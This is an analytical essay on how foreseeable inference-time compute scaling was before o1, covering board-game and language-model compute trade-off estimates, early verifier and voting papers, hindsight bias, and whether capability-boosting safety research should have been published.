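The first measurements of the trade-off between training compute and compute during play came from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jared Kaplan, who had co-written the best-known scaling laws for language models, suggested that Jones also test trained agents with different amounts of search, which ranged from 1 to 512 positions. Ten times as much training compute could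 replace about fifteen times as much compute during play, so an agent that needed to search 64 positions would need only about 4 to play equally well.

The result surprised Jones, who had thought of compute during play as much cheaper than training compute and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation was that a search has to improve the move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

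Another of Jones's findings resembles best-of-N sampling. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of its games. Christiano pointed out that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggested that skill at Hex might consist of having a larger pool of strategies to choose from, but said the match could be a coincidence.

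*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) then showed that a fitted curve could accurately extrapolate how Jones's agents would play with more search. Forecasters therefore had a way to predict the gain from more search by October 2022, at least for a game where perfect play sets a known limit.

Language models got similar estimates the following year. Villalobos and Atkinson combined published results on several techniques in July 2023. In December, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with some technique as a plain model trained with compute C′, the technique's gain is C′/C. The table sets these estimates beside Jones's:

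| Estimate | Kind of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 15 times | 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | answers that a program can check cheaply | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
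| Davidson and colleagues, chain of thought | many benchmarks | 10 times | more than 9 times |
| Davidson and colleagues, verifier ranking 100 solutions | a mathematics benchmark | 200 times | more than 26 times |

These gains are large, since a hundredfold difference in training compute is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that people could use GPT-4 to imitate, on some tasks, a model larger than any in existence. They published this second prediction, with numbers, fourteen months before o1.

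The numbers have also held up well. MIRI's later comparison of two models showed a trade of about 14 times as many tokens for a tenth of the training compute, which is within the range for most language tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, written after o1, still relies on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson for its rule of thumb that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training.

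Villalobos and Atkinson were much less sure about tasks whose answers are easy to check. They had extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and results on easier mathematics levelled off. They also expected few economically important tasks to be easy to check, though they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

Villalobos and Atkinson were about right on the technical tradeoff between training and inference compute, but they misjudged what customers would pay for. If 300 million people each ask a GPT-3-sized model for 1,000 tokens a day, answering them for a year takes about ten times as much compute as training the model did. Villalobos and Atkinson inferred that companies would keep the models they sold cheap to run, and that stronger versions using more inference compute would not be available at scale. By 2026, every major provider relied on some form of inference-time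 scaling.

Davidson and colleagues came closer to the third prediction. In one technique they surveyed, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a program checks the solutions, and the model is trained on the correct ones. They expected researchers to keep finding such techniques and combining them, but left open how much several techniques could achieve together and whether the gains would grow or shrink as models got larger.

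The most striking prediction of how large the gain would be came from Noam Brown, later a member of the o1 team, in Imbue's podcast episode *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023). Brown observed that language-model research concentrated on larger training runs while the computation used at inference stayed fixed, and expected "huge, huge gains" if researchers found a way to use more of it. But the methods that worked in poker and Go were specific to those games, and Brown called it an open question how to do the same thing in general.

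### What the founding authors looked forward to

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that their results motivated a search for methods with "more favorable scaling laws", because fine-tuning would need an enormous number of parameters. The phrase was not a forecast of inference scaling, though it can sound like one out of context. Their evidence of better scaling was mainly about training data, since verifiers gained more than fine-tuning did from additional training problems.

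"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) has a section headed "Test Time Compute", which varies the number of solutions generated per problem. The paper settles on 100 solutions because that number gave most of the benefit with modest compute, and it cautions that a longer search might find wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. It extrapolates the performance curve for model size, but not the one for the number of solutions.

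Cobbe and colleagues, who measured the gain most carefully in 2021, also wrote that one model could in principle serve as both generator and verifier, as in later systems. They kept the two separate to avoid overfitting. They took it for granted that a language model has no mechanism for correcting its own errors as it writes a solution, which reasoning models later learned to do.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues listed the extra computation as a limitation of self-consistency, but said that using only a few samples would reduce the problem because the gains levelled off quickly. They suggested that future work use votes to produce better training data, so that a model would be more accurate in a single run. Huang, Gu and colleagues did this successfully the same year.

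This suggestion is the best evidence in the founding papers for the third prediction, but Wang and colleagues wanted training to remove the need for extra samples, which is nearly the opposite of scaling. They did not propose using the saved computation for another round of voting and training, the step that would make the gain multiply.

Saunders and colleagues came closest to discussing inference compute as something to allocate. In a footnote, they speculated that with enough compute some mixture of resampling and iterative refinement would work best. Snell, Lee and colleagues tested such mixtures two years later and found that the best one depends on how hard the question is. Saunders and colleagues had guessed well about how to use a large compute budget, but they did not say in the footnote how much it would achieve.

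Madaan and colleagues recommended Self-Refine even for the strongest models, but they stopped at four rounds, so their results did not show what ten or a hundred times more computation would bring.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) discusses capability the most openly. The researchers considered scoring each step of a solution safer than scoring only its final answer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Scoring each step also picked out more correct solutions. They called this a "negative alignment tax", where an alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by making a system safer. They hoped the advantage would encourage developers to adopt the safer method.

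McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT's search in 2024 mainly as a way to balance thoroughness against false alarms. They also suspected that a single critique used too little computation for hard competition problems, which implies that checking has to grow with the effort behind the work being checked. This was a forecast of sorts, published less than three months before o1.

### Evidence that pointed the other way

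Readers at the time also had reasons to expect little from additional compute. Accuracy fell beyond 400 solutions in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, and the gains from voting flattened within 40 samples in Wang and colleagues'. Both results suggested a useful jump followed by a plateau, so a method could replace a 30-fold increase in model size and still give no reason to buy ten times more computation.

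This is the most important distinction for the second prediction. The one-off gain was visible in 2021, but the smooth, continuing gain in OpenAI's charts for o1 was not, because nobody had yet published a general method whose accuracy kept rising so steadily. The closest example was programming with unlimited attempts, where Villalobos and Atkinson saw improvement continue over six orders of magnitude, but that depends on having a test suite to identify the successful program.

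The evidence on self-correction was even less encouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues, and then Stechly and colleagues, published negative results on GPT-4 less than a year before o1. A reader of both papers could easily have concluded that longer reflection had little to offer. Few readers would have had grounds to say confidently whether training could change the result.

Davidson and colleagues wrote that the forecasting literature had given "little focus" to techniques applied after training. Their own survey would not have directed attention to inference compute in particular, because some techniques that add little of it had larger estimated gains. They estimated that retrieving relevant text was worth more than 43 times the training compute on one test of predicting text, and that the training behind InstructGPT was worth more than 3,900 times the training compute at following instructions.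 A verifier was worth 26 times the training compute but required 200 times the inference compute.

The entry that stands out in the survey is fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text. In mathematics, it was worth a more than 67-fold increase in training compute, and more than 2,000-fold when the model also voted over its answers. Both figures are lower limits, so their ratio does not give the value of voting, but a forecaster might well have looked further.

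In the interview that Sequoia Capital published, Brown recalled that the team that built o1 believed the direction was promising but that the path "was never clear". The team had far more information than any outside reader and still did not regard the result as settled.

Timing also depended on the underlying models. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* reports, in its notes on a later interview with Brown, that the gains from reasoning were possible only after GPT-4. If that is right, no experiment with the models of 2021 or 2022 could have revealed the full effect. Researchers could still have noticed a trend, because Wang and colleagues' table already showed that better models gained more from voting.

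### Hindsight and selective quotation

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. A history of inference scaling is prone to this bias because its author starts from o1 and looks for early signs. Almost any successful technique will have some, because researchers routinely suggest extensions of their work and readers forget the suggestions that led nowhere.

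Most of the founding papers contain passages that could be quoted for either side. Cobbe and colleagues hoped for better scaling laws but also warned about solutions that fool the verifier. Wang and colleagues proposed training on votes but also remarked that gains level off. Irving and colleagues mention test-time debates only in half a sentence, in parentheses, in a long paper on training. Quoting that half-sentence alone would make them appear to have predicted inference-time scaling, which they were not discussing.

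One check on foreseeability is how other ideas with equally promising beginnings turned out. Multi-agent debate raised accuracy in 2023, but Huang, Chen and colleagues then got higher accuracy from a plain vote over the same number of responses. Iterated amplification is a mixed case. Its general loop seems to have anticipated later work, but its central mechanism, in which a person splits questions into smaller ones, has little to do with how DeepSeek trained R1. A reader who believed the whole proposal in 2018 would probably have invested in the wrong place, despite being right about the loop.

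Forecasts with dates and numbers are less vulnerable to this problem. Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed the evidence before anyone knew the outcome, and their central estimate was that inference could replace ten to a hundred times as much training compute. That is a reasonable measure of what an attentive reader could have expected in mid-2023, but it is too generous for 2021 or early 2022, when most of their data did not exist.

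Some early statements were based on more than luck. In 2017, Christiano described training a model to reproduce the results of its own extra computation, gave reasons for expecting it to work, and then tested it. Brown had seen the value of search in poker. Both reasoned from working systems, and they reached similar expectations from different starting points.

### Whether the gains should have weighed on publication

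*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* supplies the premise for criticising these papers by asking safety researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities and to count capability gains as a possible downside of their work. A critic could argue from this that the researchers did not need to forecast the gain from compute, because they had already measured it. Voting required only repeated sampling, so anyone with access to a model could copy the method the day the paper appeared, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

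Davidson and colleagues further support this argument. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but the techniques they surveyed typically needed less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A published technique can therefore improve many people's systems at once, including systems whose developers never planned for it. On this view, authors could at least have told the developers of leading models first, or delayed publishing the details until evaluators had tested the effect on dangerous abilities.

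The best argument against secrecy is that it would have kept the measurements from evaluators too. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that safety researchers can use extra inference to preview abilities that will later become common. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protections before a model reaches a dangerous level, because later techniques may raise its abilities. Neither idea would have occurred to many people without published measurements. The argument is convincing for voting, which is so simple that a delay would have hidden little, but weaker for a complete recipe for training a reasoning model, which takes skill to reproduce and improves a model's abilities much more.

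Others would object to the word "externality", since higher scores were the stated aim of voting and verifiers. Even the oversight proposals openly sought capable systems. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for their work. The first was that it would let machine learning perform new tasks, and the second was safety. Calling such gains an accidental by-product of safety research misreports these stated aims.

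The objection rules out the idea that safety researchers stumbled on inference scaling while looking for something else, but it doesn't show that their work had no externality. Economists call a steelworks' smoke an externality, even though the steelworks intends to make steel, because people who neither buy nor sell the steel have to breathe it. Similarly, a researcher can intend a gain in capability without counting the risk that faster progress imposes on everyone else, and "externality" then applies to the risk rather than the gain.

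A different defence is that others would have found the methods anyway, and there is good evidence of parallel discovery. Cobbe and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who were at the same time training a model to write and rank mathematical solutions, and Nichols and colleagues, who had ranked sampled continuations of stories in 2020. Brown came to inference compute through poker. Christiano's loop closely resembled expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues had published in 2017 for the game of Hex. If progress also had to wait for models as strong as GPT-4, holding back one paper in 2022 might not have changed the date of o1.

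This defence is strong for any single paper but weaker for all of them together. If Wang and colleagues had not published voting and another team had done so six months later, the direct loss would have been six months of better scores. The indirect effect is harder to estimate, because work on verifiers, training on votes and adaptive sampling might also have started later. According to Brown, poker researchers had underrated search for years, so an idea can be available long before people act on it. Nobody has measured how much these papers changed the timing.

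The defence that the capability gain was inevitable also weakens the case that the papers made AI safer. If another team would soon have published model-written critiques, then Saunders and colleagues brought forward the benefit to oversight by only a few months, just as they did the capability gain.

The last position is that the gains were real but the safety benefits justified them. Leike and colleagues argued that training an aligned system should bring no disadvantage in cost or performance, since otherwise developers would have an incentive to build unaligned ones. Irving and colleagues likewise wanted safe approaches to compete with unsafe alternatives. By this reasoning, safety methods that also improve performance are the most likely to spread, and this "negative alignment tax" is worth advertising. A critic model that finds bugs human reviewers miss helps with supervision now, and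 supervision will matter more as AI systems take on work that people cannot check.

The best reply is still from a commenter on Christiano's 2017 post. A developer who ignores safety can use the same amplification loop with fewer restrictions, and will probably get a stronger system. The commenter guessed that OpenAI had only a 5 percent chance of building an aligned version within twice the time an unrestricted one would take, but the argument does not depend on that number. If a technique helps careful and careless developers equally, the careful ones are no better placed than before unless it also makes their systems easier to supervise.

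Critiques have the clearest value for supervision, but they improved a model's own answers no more than plain resampling did. Voting and verifiers raised scores far more, but the papers on them claimed little benefit for oversight. Defending the research on safety grounds therefore works best for the papers that contributed least to the gain from compute. The critics' case is strongest against the voting and verifier papers, which never claimed to be safety research.
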